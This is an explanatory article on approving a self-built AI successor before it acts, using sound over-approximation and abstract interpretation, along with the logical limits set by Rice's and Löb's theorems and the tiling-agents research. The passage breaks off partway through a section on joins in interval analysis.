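# Verifying a successor AI by bounding its behaviour with sound over-approximation

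## Why a system would bound its successor instead of running it

An AI system that writes software can also write the software that will replace it. A successor is any program that a system builds to act after it or in its place, including a rewritten version of itself. The changes can be small. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats a patch to an agent's code, a reworded prompt, a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's trained weights) and a new policy for using tools as the same kind of update, because each leaves a different program running.

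Deciding whether a successor may take over requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what the successor must always or never do. Static program analysis establishes facts about programs without running them. It can check a program against a specification by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour of the program and perhaps some impossible ones. If nothing in that set breaks the specification, nothing the program does can break it.

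Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed verifying systems that modify themselves, possibly many times, as a separate research problem. Part of the difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons as it does. They left open whether other verification methods of similar strength would have similar problems, and the same question applies to over-approximation.

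A successor has to be approved before it acts, because a bad one may never return control. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) builds this order into a formal model. The agent makes one observation and picks one action, which determines both what happens outside it (a robot arm moves, say) and what program it will be afterwards. Rewriting its code and leaving it alone are therefore both choices of action. The agent has a fallback policy, which might be "do nothing", and a clever component that is not fully trusted. When that component proposes something better, it must attach a formal proof that the proposal does at least as well as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback action if the check fails. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly proposes that, in programming languages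 where a program can alter itself, each alteration must carry a proof.

### What a trial run leaves open

Running a successor somewhere harmless shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) uses the example of a small program that divides a by b through repeated subtraction. The program sets a quotient q to 0 and a remainder r to a. While r is at least b, it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. With a = 5 and b = 2, it correctly stops at q = 2 and r = 1. That run doesn't show what happens when b = 0, which the program also allows. In that case r never shrinks and the loop never ends. Even a tester who tried b = 0 could not be sure of the fault, because a run that will never end looks the same from outside as one that needs another hour.

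Testing every input is impractical for all but tiny programs. A division routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion of them a second would need about 585 years. An agent is even harder to test this way, because its input is the whole history of what it has observed.

Moser and colleagues prove that exhaustive simulation is a reliable way to search for improvements when the running time is capped and the number of candidates is fixed and finite. The guarantee covers only behaviour within the cap.

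The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle, because tracing everything the successor would do in a situation takes about as much computation as letting the successor do it. The system must also simulate the world around the successor, and that world contains the system. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that an agent that models its environment in every detail must also model itself in every detail, so its self-model must be as big as the whole agent.

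Another reason is that a system cannot list in advance the particular choices of a successor smart enough to be worth building. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge found that he could not write convincingly about minds greater than human ones, because at that point "extrapolation breaks down", as quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda for MIRI applies the point to successors. If a parent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter.

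A reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* fairly objects that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This shows that, for programs whose code is open to inspection, the principle is about limited time and computing power. But working through the program by hand is running Deep Blue very slowly. A system that must decide before its successor acts, and with less computing power than the successor will use, can't do the same, so the principle still applies to it even in this weaker form.

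A system that can't predict its successor's moves can still know a good deal about them. Deep Blue's programmers did not know how it would play against Kasparov, but as *Vingean reflection* describes it, they understood how the program searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe it was trying to win. Fallenstein and Soares make this kind of knowledge precise. Their agent tries to prove that, for every observation the successor might make, the action it then takes is at least as good as the fallback. This statement covers every observation without specifying any particular action. An over-approximation yields statements of the same form, such as "every state the successor can reach lies in this set", and a system can sometimes prove one without working out a single move.

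### States, bounds and verdicts

Program analysts make "everything the successor could do" precise by defining the set of states it can reach. A program's state is its current position in the code and the current values of its variables. A transition relation, usually written τ, contains the pair (s, s′) whenever one step can take the program from s to s′. If I is the set of states in which the program may start, the reachable states R are those at the end of some finite chain s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ belongs to I and each consecutive pair belongs to τ. For the division program, R is infinite because a and b can be any non-negative integers.

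A safety property requires, in Urban's phrase, that "nothing bad ever happens". A single finite run can refute it. "The remainder r never becomes negative" is a safety property of the division program, but "the program eventually stops" is not, because no finite run can refute it. The simplest safety properties specify a set F of forbidden states, and the program is safe if R and F have no state in common. The University of Freiburg's *Abstract interpretation* lecture slides define a safety proof as a demonstration that this overlap is empty.

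The analyst usually cannot compute R, so works with sets that approximate it. An over-approximation O contains all of R, while an under-approximation U contains only states from R, and perhaps very few of them. Testing produces an under-approximation, and so do some methods that look exhaustive. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, gives the example of bounded model checking, which explores only the start of each run and so can miss an error that comes later.

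If O contains no forbidden state, neither does R, and the verdict is "satisfies". If U contains a forbidden state, the program can reach it, and the verdict is "violates". If O contains a forbidden state but U does not, the verdict is "unknown". The program may be faulty, or it may be unable to reach any of the forbidden states in O, which analysts call a false alarm.

Urban explains false alarms with a shopping bill. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, which makes $75.60. A shopper who rounds each price up to the next ten dollars gets $90. The bill can't exceed that estimate, so anyone carrying $100 knows they have enough without doing the exact sum. Someone carrying $85 also has enough but can't tell from the estimate, which is a false alarm. Rounding up to the next five dollars instead gives $80, which is close enough to the real total to show that $85 will cover it.

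Likewise, if the analysis of the division program records only that r is an integer, the verdict on "r never becomes negative" is "unknown", because an integer can be negative. Suppose the analysis instead records that r is at least 0. This is true at the start, because r begins as a, and it stays true after each pass through the loop, because the program subtracts b only when r is at least b. It excludes every negative value, so the verdict is "satisfies". The argument covers every pair of inputs, including those with b = 0, on which a test run would never finish.

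### Two kinds of error

A checker is a fixed procedure that always terminates and either accepts or rejects a proposed successor. It accepts if the verdict is "satisfies" and rejects on the other two verdicts. It is sound if every successor it accepts satisfies the specification, and complete if it accepts every successor that satisfies the specification. Slides from Lund University write soundness as A(φ) ⇒ P(φ) and completeness as P(φ) ⇒ A(φ), for an analysis A, a property P and every program φ.

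A verifier can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. In ordinary software development these errors are often comparable nuisances, since one leaves a bug and the other wastes an afternoon, but with a successor AI a missed fault can be much more serious than a false alarm.

| Error | Guarantee that excludes it | Cost when the program is a successor |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts a successor that violates the specification | Soundness | The faulty program acts in the world, may build further successors, and may control the means of replacing it |
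| The checker rejects a successor that satisfies the specification | Completeness | The present system carries on; it loses an improvement, or has to find a more precise analysis or a design that is easier to check |

The risk of wrongly accepting a successor also compounds over generations. If each acceptance has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, a chain of a hundred acceptances has only about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. This is a reason to prefer a sound method, although wrongly rejecting a successor can also be harmful, since the present system may have a dangerous fault that the successor would have repaired.

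Soundness alone is also easy to achieve. A checker that rejects every modification is sound, but it prevents the system from ever improving. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore adds a second requirement, that the probabilities of accepting a good modification sum to infinity over all future steps. If the sum is finite, the system almost surely stops improving after finitely many steps.

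### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker can be both sound and complete for programs in general, although such a checker would be preferable. The reason is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H returns no. H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

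In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything else about what programs compute. Let φₙ be the function that program n computes, in a numbering of all programs. This function is partial, meaning that it has no value for inputs on which the program never stops. Let C be any set of partial computable functions, and let A be the set of all n for which φₙ belongs to C. Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* states that if A is computable, then C is either empty or the set of all partial computable functions. A is computable if some program always halts and correctly decides, for every n, whether n belongs to A.

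Lecture notes from Brown University attach two conditions to the properties the theorem covers. They must be non-trivial, so that some programs have the property and others lack it. They must also be extensional, which means that two programs with the same input-output behaviour either both have the property or both lack it. The proof turns a decider for such a property into a decider for halting. Take a program E whose halting is in question and a program F that has the property. Build a third program that first runs E, throws the result away, and then does what F does. If E halts, the combination behaves like F and has the property. If E does not halt, the combination never outputs anything. Provided that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property, the decider's answer about the combination reveals whether E halts. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works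 with an F that lacks it.)

Safety properties often concern what a program does while running, not just its final output, so Rice's theorem as originally stated doesn't quite cover them, but the same argument works. Suppose a program runs E, preventing E from taking the forbidden action, and then takes that action itself. The program violates the specification exactly if E halts.

The theorem excludes only a procedure that always stops and is right about every program. According to Lund University's slides, no analysis can be sound, complete and decidable at once. Giving up decidability means allowing the procedure to search forever on some programs. That suits a system waiting for a decision poorly, and if the system set a deadline, it would have to treat no answer as "unknown" anyway. Giving up completeness leaves a checker that always stops and never wrongly accepts. Brown University's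 example is a halting analysis in which "true" means that the program definitely halts and "false" means only that it might halt. A crude version could return "true" for programs that have no loops or recursion and whose instructions all finish, and "false" for all others. It would be sound, always terminate, and be right about many programs. The theorem also does not cover properties of the code or the machinery. For example, "halts within five steps" is not a property of the function computed, as the article *Rice's theorem* notes, and it can be decided by running the program for five steps.

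Recent papers differ on how much this matters for self-improvement, though more in tone than in mathematics. Moser and colleagues prove that no always-halting checker can accept exactly the updates that are improvements, a result they describe as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification, and concludes that only a narrow AI, one that has stopped changing in the relevant sense, can be automatically certified to stay safe. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the same theorem limits recursive self-improvement but doesn't rule it out.

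The milder reading seems better for a system that checks each successor as it comes. Rice's theorem concerns all programs, including ones written to defeat analysis, but a system that builds its own successor has some choice over what it builds. If the checker returns "unknown", the system can rewrite the program in a form that is easier to bound. Even *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* allows for safety methods that give up the exactness of the guarantee, as over-approximation does.

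Engineers have relied on incomplete checkers for years. Urban describes abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of states instead of on single states, as an integral part of developing safety-critical software for aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear plants and cars. The lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation* highlight Astrée, an analyser that engineers used to prove the absence of bugs in Airbus control software. But a successor that is cleverer than its builder is very different from a flight controller. MIRI's agenda suggests that program verification could hold a "smart" military drone to its rules of engagement, but treats an artificial general running an entire war as a different problem. "Never fire inside this zone" is a usable specification for either, but most of what could go wrong with the general has no such short description.

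## Löb's theorem and proofs about a successor

A system can also approve a successor by proving in a formal logic that the successor meets its specification. This becomes difficult when the successor reasons the same way, choosing its own actions by proving things about them. The first system must then show that whatever the successor proves is true. Theorems by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 severely limit its ability to do so.

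### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof. Two examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which gives the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, which gives the usual axioms for set theory. Because numbers can encode texts, a theory that includes basic arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let □P stand for "T proves P".

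Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, written ¬□(0 = 1).

Löb's theorem says that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. This is surprising, because □P → P says only that P is true if T proves it, and one would expect a respectable theory to prove that for every P. In fact T proves it only where it can prove P anyway. The result follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

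1. Suppose that T proves □P → P but does not prove P.
2. Let T′ be T with ¬P as an extra axiom. T′ is consistent, because if ¬P led to a contradiction, T would prove P.
3. T′ proves ¬□P, since □P would give P, which contradicts the new axiom.
4. ¬□P means that T does not prove P. By the reasoning in step 2, which T′ can carry out itself, it follows that T′ is consistent.
5. So T′ is consistent and proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, and T proves P.

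The reflection principle for T is the statement that whatever T proves is true. No single formula of T can express this, so logicians write it as the collection of all statements □P → P. Consistency is the case where P is 0 = 1. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) distinguishes this "local" form of reflection from a "uniform" one, which also covers general claims such as "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

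Consistency is also enough for statements that say an easily checked condition holds for every number. The same paper notes that even a weak arithmetic proves consistency equivalent to reflection for these statements. Safety properties can take this form, for example "no number encodes a run of this program that reaches a forbidden state". To rely on a successor's proofs of such properties, a system therefore needs only to establish that the successor's theory is consistent. If the two share a theory, the system cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

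### An agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only after proving it acceptable. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design can approve successors of the same design, which can then approve their own successors.

Suppose that a parent A reasons in T and is considering a successor B that also reasons in T. Call an action b safe if B would not break the specification by taking it. A's argument for building B has four lines:

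1. B's code allows an action b only after B has found a valid proof in T that b is safe.
2. So, for every action b that B takes, T proves that b is safe.
3. So every action b that B takes is safe.
4. So building B is safe.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code, and line 2 restates it. Line 4 follows from line 3. To get from line 2 to line 3, A needs the reflection principle that, for every b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle only if it also proves that every b is safe, including the most reckless action B could take. A therefore cannot reach line 3. This is the Löbian obstacle, the inability of a consistent proof system to prove, in general, that whatever a successor proves in the same system is true.

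Fallenstein and Soares's agent with a fallback policy has the same gap. Their argument for a successor makes two assumptions about the world: that the action installs the successor, and that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the old one. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) shows that worlds with a suitable network of causes and effects meet the conditions for a similar proof. The remaining assumption is reflection. If T proved reflection for its own theorems, it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

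The parent does not have this problem with a proof it can inspect. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can conclude only that a proof exists. It still has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. A small change to the machine's rules fixes this by letting it act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A. A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the parent must endorse all its future proofs before any of them exist.

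*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates the obstacle with a toy model. Someone asks a program X either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it and every program further down the line of accepted successors say yes to chocolate. X has an oracle that correctly reports whether PA proves any given statement.

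A natural design for X is to accept chocolate and to accept Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. If everything PA proves is true, this X is a winner, yet it rejects an exact copy of itself because PA cannot prove that X is a winner. Let L be a program that refuses chocolate, so that PA proves L is not a winner. If PA proved that X is a winner, it would also prove that X rejects L, and hence that PA does not prove "L is a winner". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

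### Why this is not undecidability

The Löbian obstacle is different from the limit that Rice's theorem sets on checkers, though the two are easy to confuse. A sound checker has to reject some safe successors, which a cautious system can often accept because they may be odd programs that nobody would want to build. But the Löbian obstacle rules out even the most ordinary successor, an unchanged copy of the system.

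More computing power does not remove the Löbian obstacle either. In the chocolate example, X still rejects its copy even though the oracle could settle whether any ordinary program halts. The Löbian obstacle and undecidability also have different remedies. Rewriting a successor can get around undecidability, but it does not help with the Löbian obstacle if the new version still relies on proofs in the parent's own theory. A parent with a stronger theory can endorse everything the successor proves, but Rice's theorem still applies to that parent.

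### The opposite danger

A designer might try to add the missing principle as an axiom. A theory can include its own reflection principle, but by Löb's theorem it then proves everything, so an agent using it could justify any action.

Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show that too much trust in a later self causes problems even without formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed, so waiting is fine. The later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button because it cannot endorse its later self's arguments. A repair for the Löbian obstacle should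 not bring the paradox back.

### Changing the successor's theory

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. A parent that uses T₇ can complete the four-line argument for a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the reflection principle for T₆. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent can rewrite itself in this way only seven times. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because the levels are indexed by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

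The successors also lose mathematical ability. A Goodstein sequence is a sequence of whole numbers that may grow enormously before it falls to zero. PA can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number reaches zero, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence does. Adding PA's reflection principle makes the general statement provable.

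Removing axioms leads to a similar descent. PA has infinitely many axioms, and as *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) explains, it proves the consistency of any finite set of its axioms. A parent with all of PA can therefore rely on the safety proofs of a successor that uses only the first thousand axioms, but that successor cannot approve a copy of itself.

Another idea is an endless sequence of theories in which each Tₙ includes the reflection principle for the next one, Tₙ₊₁. Every parent could then trust proofs in its successor's theory without any theory including its own reflection principle. The plain version fails because T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can then derive its own reflection principle, which makes it inconsistent.

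Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by attaching a condition on n to each reflection axiom. The underlying theory can prove the condition for each n separately but not for all n at once. One such condition is "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory". The endless sequence is then consistent, but T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n. With this example, an agent using T₀ would hold the strange belief that standard set theory is inconsistent.

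Benja Fallenstein then found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Fallenstein and Soares report that each theory proves reflection for the next one, but only for statements that some checkable condition holds at every time. Their example of such a condition is "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world." An agent could use the sequence to justify any number of rewrites. The restriction excludes goals like getting the button pressed eventually, but it fits safety properties well. This therefore looks like the most useful of the logical repairs for approving successors. An agent still cannot use it to approve an exact copy of itself, because each successor must use the next theory in the sequence. Fallenstein and Soares consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

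Parametric polymorphism, also from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses the same theory for every agent. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms do not specify. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, as long as κ is greater than 0.

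The theory is consistent because the new axioms are trivially true when κ is 0, and if they are true when κ is n, they are also true when κ is n + 1. Someone reasoning outside the theory can therefore take κ to be as large as they like and conclude that the agents stay safe for that many steps. The agents cannot conclude this because they have a guarantee only for an unknown number of steps, and they cannot rule out that the number is zero.

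### Weakening what counts as endorsement

Weaver lets an agent act on something weaker than truth. Weaver's theory adds a predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. If a statement A holds, it is assertible, but the theory has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also drops the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility. With these changes, the theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem.

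An agent may then act when it has proved that the condition for acting is assertible. This is more useful than the earlier fix of letting it act on provability. An agent can prove that every instance of a general statement is provable and still be unable to prove the general statement. Weaver shows that every consistent theory containing PA has this gap, but his rule allows the agent to act anyway. He also proves that if the axioms of the original theory are true, the enlarged theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

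For successors that act on their own, Weaver also assigns the agents depths κ₁, κ₂, and so on, each one less than the one before. An agent acts if it can prove that reaching the goal is assertible to its depth ("assertible that it is assertible that ..."). Endorsing a successor's proofs adds one layer, so every agent can approve the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot count down forever, but the theory is consistent because any finite part of the countdown is possible. The agents prove only that reaching the goal is assertible to some unspecified depth, not that they will reach it. Weaver accepts that this is "nonstandard" and thinks something of the kind is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

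Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proof with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their system assigns a probability to every statement, including statements about its own probabilities. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can therefore specify its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

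That small vagueness is enough to avoid the usual paradoxes. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half". If the probability were less than one half, the system would be certain that G is true and give it probability 1. If it were more than one half, the system would be certain that G is false and give it probability 0. So the probability is exactly one half, and the system cannot determine whether it is slightly less. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based agents, and no computer can feasibly run it.

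### Limits on the length of proofs

A real successor has finite memory, so it will never handle a proof longer than some number k of symbols. For any given k, T can prove that if P has a proof in T of at most k symbols, then P is true. Either such a proof exists, in which case T proves P, or T can confirm that none exists by checking every string of at most k symbols. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) formulates this idea as a finite reflection principle, with a separate statement for each length.

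Checking every text takes time exponential in k, but shorter proofs exist. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) collects results showing that a strong enough theory can prove its own consistency for proofs up to a given length, using a proof whose size is only polynomial in that length. A parent can therefore endorse a successor that uses the same theory if the parent fixes the length limit in advance. Endorsing a successor with a stronger theory may require much longer proofs. According to the same paper, proofs of bounded consistency for the next theory up, which is T with T's consistency added as an axiom, are conjectured to be long.

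The parent also cannot leave the limit on proof length unspecified. "For every k, if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P" amounts to □P → P, so Löb's theorem applies again. Letting P depend on k does not help either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded version of Löb's theorem, following work by Andrew Critch. Suppose T proves, for all k above some threshold, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then for every large enough k, φ(k) has such a proof.

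That paper applies the theorem to a game between programs that can read each other's code. If a program cooperates only when it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, two copies of it will cooperate with each other. But the same theorem is a problem for a parent checking its successor. If φ(k) is the statement that a reckless action is safe for k steps, a parent that could prove reflection for φ(k) would also prove that the action is safe.

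### Recent work on trust between agents

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The design tiles if the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

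This is easy to prove for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, provided that its effects on the world depend only on its actions and not on how it computes them. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same effects as some policy without it, so self-modification cannot be better. But such an agent has already settled all its later choices, so it does not need to trust a later self.

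Demski and colleagues' more interesting theorem covers an agent that decides one situation at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. It needs stronger assumptions: each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change itself, not that it can safely approve a more capable successor.

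Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The second paper drops the first's assumption that self-modifying actions form a separate class and always work, and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice. An error of size ε gives the agent an incentive of at most ε to modify itself, and under further assumptions the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. However, occasional large errors can still continue indefinitely, and a single mistaken handover to a successor may be irreversible.

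Demski has since worked on a question closer to what happens at AI companies. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model built on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents progress by AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

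Systems that already rewrite parts of themselves mostly do not use proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) surveys such systems and finds that they rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores to judge a change.

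## Abstract domains and why their verdicts are sound

Abstract interpretation computes an over-approximation by running a program on descriptions of sets of states, such as "the total is between 0 and 102". Patrick Cousot, in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, traces the idea to 1973, when Radhia Cousot watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct at a summer school. Dijkstra's proofs relied on invariants, facts that hold whenever a run reaches a given point in the program. He invented each invariant himself, and she wanted to calculate them. The Cousots published the general theory in *Abstract Interpretation* (1977).

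A small program shows how the method works. A controller starts a total at 0 and adds 3 as long as the total is below 100. The total goes 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 99 and 102, where the controller stops. The obvious right answer makes it easy to see where an analysis loses precision.

### Reachable states as a fixpoint

The loop head is the point where the controller compares the total with 100. Let F be the function that takes a set X of possible totals at the loop head and returns the starting total together with every total that one more pass can produce:

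F(X) = {0} ∪ {x + 3 : x ∈ X and x < 100}

Applying F repeatedly to the empty set gives {0}, then {0, 3}, then {0, 3, 6}. After 35 applications the set contains every multiple of 3 from 0 to 102. Applying F again leaves the set unchanged, which makes it a fixpoint of F.

F also has larger fixpoints. One is the set of all integers up to 102, because every number in it is 3 more than another number in it. No run produces a negative total, so this set is not the set of reachable totals. The reachable totals are the least fixpoint, the one contained in all the others. For any program, if F(X) is the set of starting states together with every state that one step can reach from X, then the least fixpoint of F is the set R of reachable states. Program analysts call R the program's collecting semantics.

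*Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives two ways to obtain R, the least fixpoint of F. The first uses Kleene's theorem and works from below, applying F repeatedly to the empty set, perhaps infinitely often. The second uses Tarski's theorem and works from above, taking the intersection of all sets X for which F(X) ⊆ X. Such a set, called a post-fixpoint, contains every starting state, and no step leads out of it. An analysis that cannot compute R can look for a post-fixpoint instead, since every post-fixpoint contains R.

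A true statement about a program does not always give a post-fixpoint. The controller's total is never 50, but the set of all numbers except 50 is not a post-fixpoint, because it contains 47 and one step leads from 47 to 50. To prove the statement, an analysis has to find a stronger one, such as "the total is a multiple of 3", which gives a post-fixpoint that excludes 50.

### Abstraction and concretisation

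An abstract domain is a family of simple descriptions, such as intervals, that stand for sets of states. The concretisation map γ takes a description to the set it stands for. For intervals, γ([0, 2]) = {0, 1, 2}. The abstraction map α takes a set to its most precise description, so α({0, 2}) = [0, 2]. A separate description, ⊥, stands for the empty set.

Write a ⊑ b if the description a is at least as precise as b, which for intervals means that a lies inside b. The maps α and γ form a Galois connection if, for every set X and every description a,

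α(X) ⊑ a exactly when X ⊆ γ(a).

If a is α(X), the left side is true, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)), which means that abstraction never loses a state. If a is any description that covers X, then α(X) ⊑ a, so no such description is more precise than α(X). But abstraction can add states. For the controller, α(R) is [0, 102], which stands for 103 whole numbers, 68 of which the controller never reaches.

Some domains have no suitable α. For example, if the descriptions are polygons, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because cutting off a corner always gives a tighter one. Cousot and Cousot (1992) developed versions of the theory that do not need a Galois connection. Soundness needs only a γ that respects the order, meaning that if a ⊑ b, then γ(a) ⊆ γ(b).

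Without a soundness proof, even the simplest domain can give wrong results. An early analysis of signs by Michel Sintzoff used the rule that a negative number times a positive one is negative. Cousot and Cousot (2014), in *Abstract Interpretation: Past, Present and Future*, give −1 × 0 = 0 as a counterexample, since the analysis did not handle zero properly. Miné describes a similar error in a domain that can describe a value as "at least 0" or "at most 0" but not as exactly 0. An analysis that combines the two descriptions may find that no value satisfies both, although 0 does. Adding a description for 0 solves the problem.

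### Why the bound contains every reachable state

To run a program on descriptions, an analyser needs an abstract version f# of each operation f. The version is sound if, for every description a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

In other words, applying the real operation to any state that a covers gives a state that f#(a) covers. To add 3 to an interval, the analyser adds 3 to both ends, which is exact. To double an interval, it doubles both ends, which is sound but not exact, because doubling the integers 0 and 1 gives only 0 and 2, while [0, 2] also contains 1. An operation that always returns "any number" is also sound, but useless.

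A sequence of sound operations is also sound. If f# and g# are sound, then g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))). The designer of an analyser therefore only has to prove soundness once for each kind of instruction, and soundness for whole programs follows.

Precision does not carry over in the same way. Miné gives an example in which a program doubles a whole number from [0, 1] and keeps the result only if it is at most 1, so the only possible output is 0. The best interval version of doubling gives [0, 2], and the best interval version of the test cuts this to [0, 1]. The final interval still includes 1, even though each step was as precise as intervals allow.

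For the central proof, let F# be a sound abstract version of F, and suppose the analyser has found an abstract post-fixpoint, meaning a description a with F#(a) ⊑ a.

1. F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)), because F# is sound.
2. γ(F#(a)) ⊆ γ(a), because F#(a) ⊑ a and γ respects the order.
3. So F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(a). The set γ(a) contains every starting state, and no step leads out of it.
4. Every reachable state lies at the end of a finite chain of steps from a starting state. The chain begins in γ(a) and never leaves it, so R ⊆ γ(a).

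The verdict "satisfies" is therefore correct whenever γ(a) contains no forbidden state.

The proof does not depend on how the analyser found a. It could be a guess or the output of an untrusted program, because checking it takes only one application of F# and one comparison. The description also does not have to be the best available.

The proof depends on F correctly describing what the machine does. Miné's tutorial uses unlimited whole numbers, but the integers in most computers wrap around when they get too large. Suppose a controller kept its total in a single byte, which holds values from −128 to 127, and added 3 while the total was below 127. The total would go from 126 to −127, although an analysis with unlimited numbers would prove that it is never negative. A sound analysis of that controller has to include the wrap-around in F.

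F can also account for values the analyst does not know exactly. Miné models a sensor reading as an interval of all the values the sensor might return, so the analysis covers every one of them. Intervals also account for rounding errors in decimal arithmetic. The analyser multiplies the exact result by a small interval around 1 and adds a small interval around 0.

### Join, widening and narrowing

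Different paths through a program often lead to the same point. The join, written ⊔, combines their descriptions into one that covers both. For intervals, [0, 0] ⊔ [3, 3] = [0, 3], which adds the spurious values 1 and 2. At the controller's loop head, the analyser joins the starting value with the result of one more pass:

F#(a) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((a ⊓ (−∞, 99]) + 3)

Here ⊓ keeps the part of a that passes the test "below 100".

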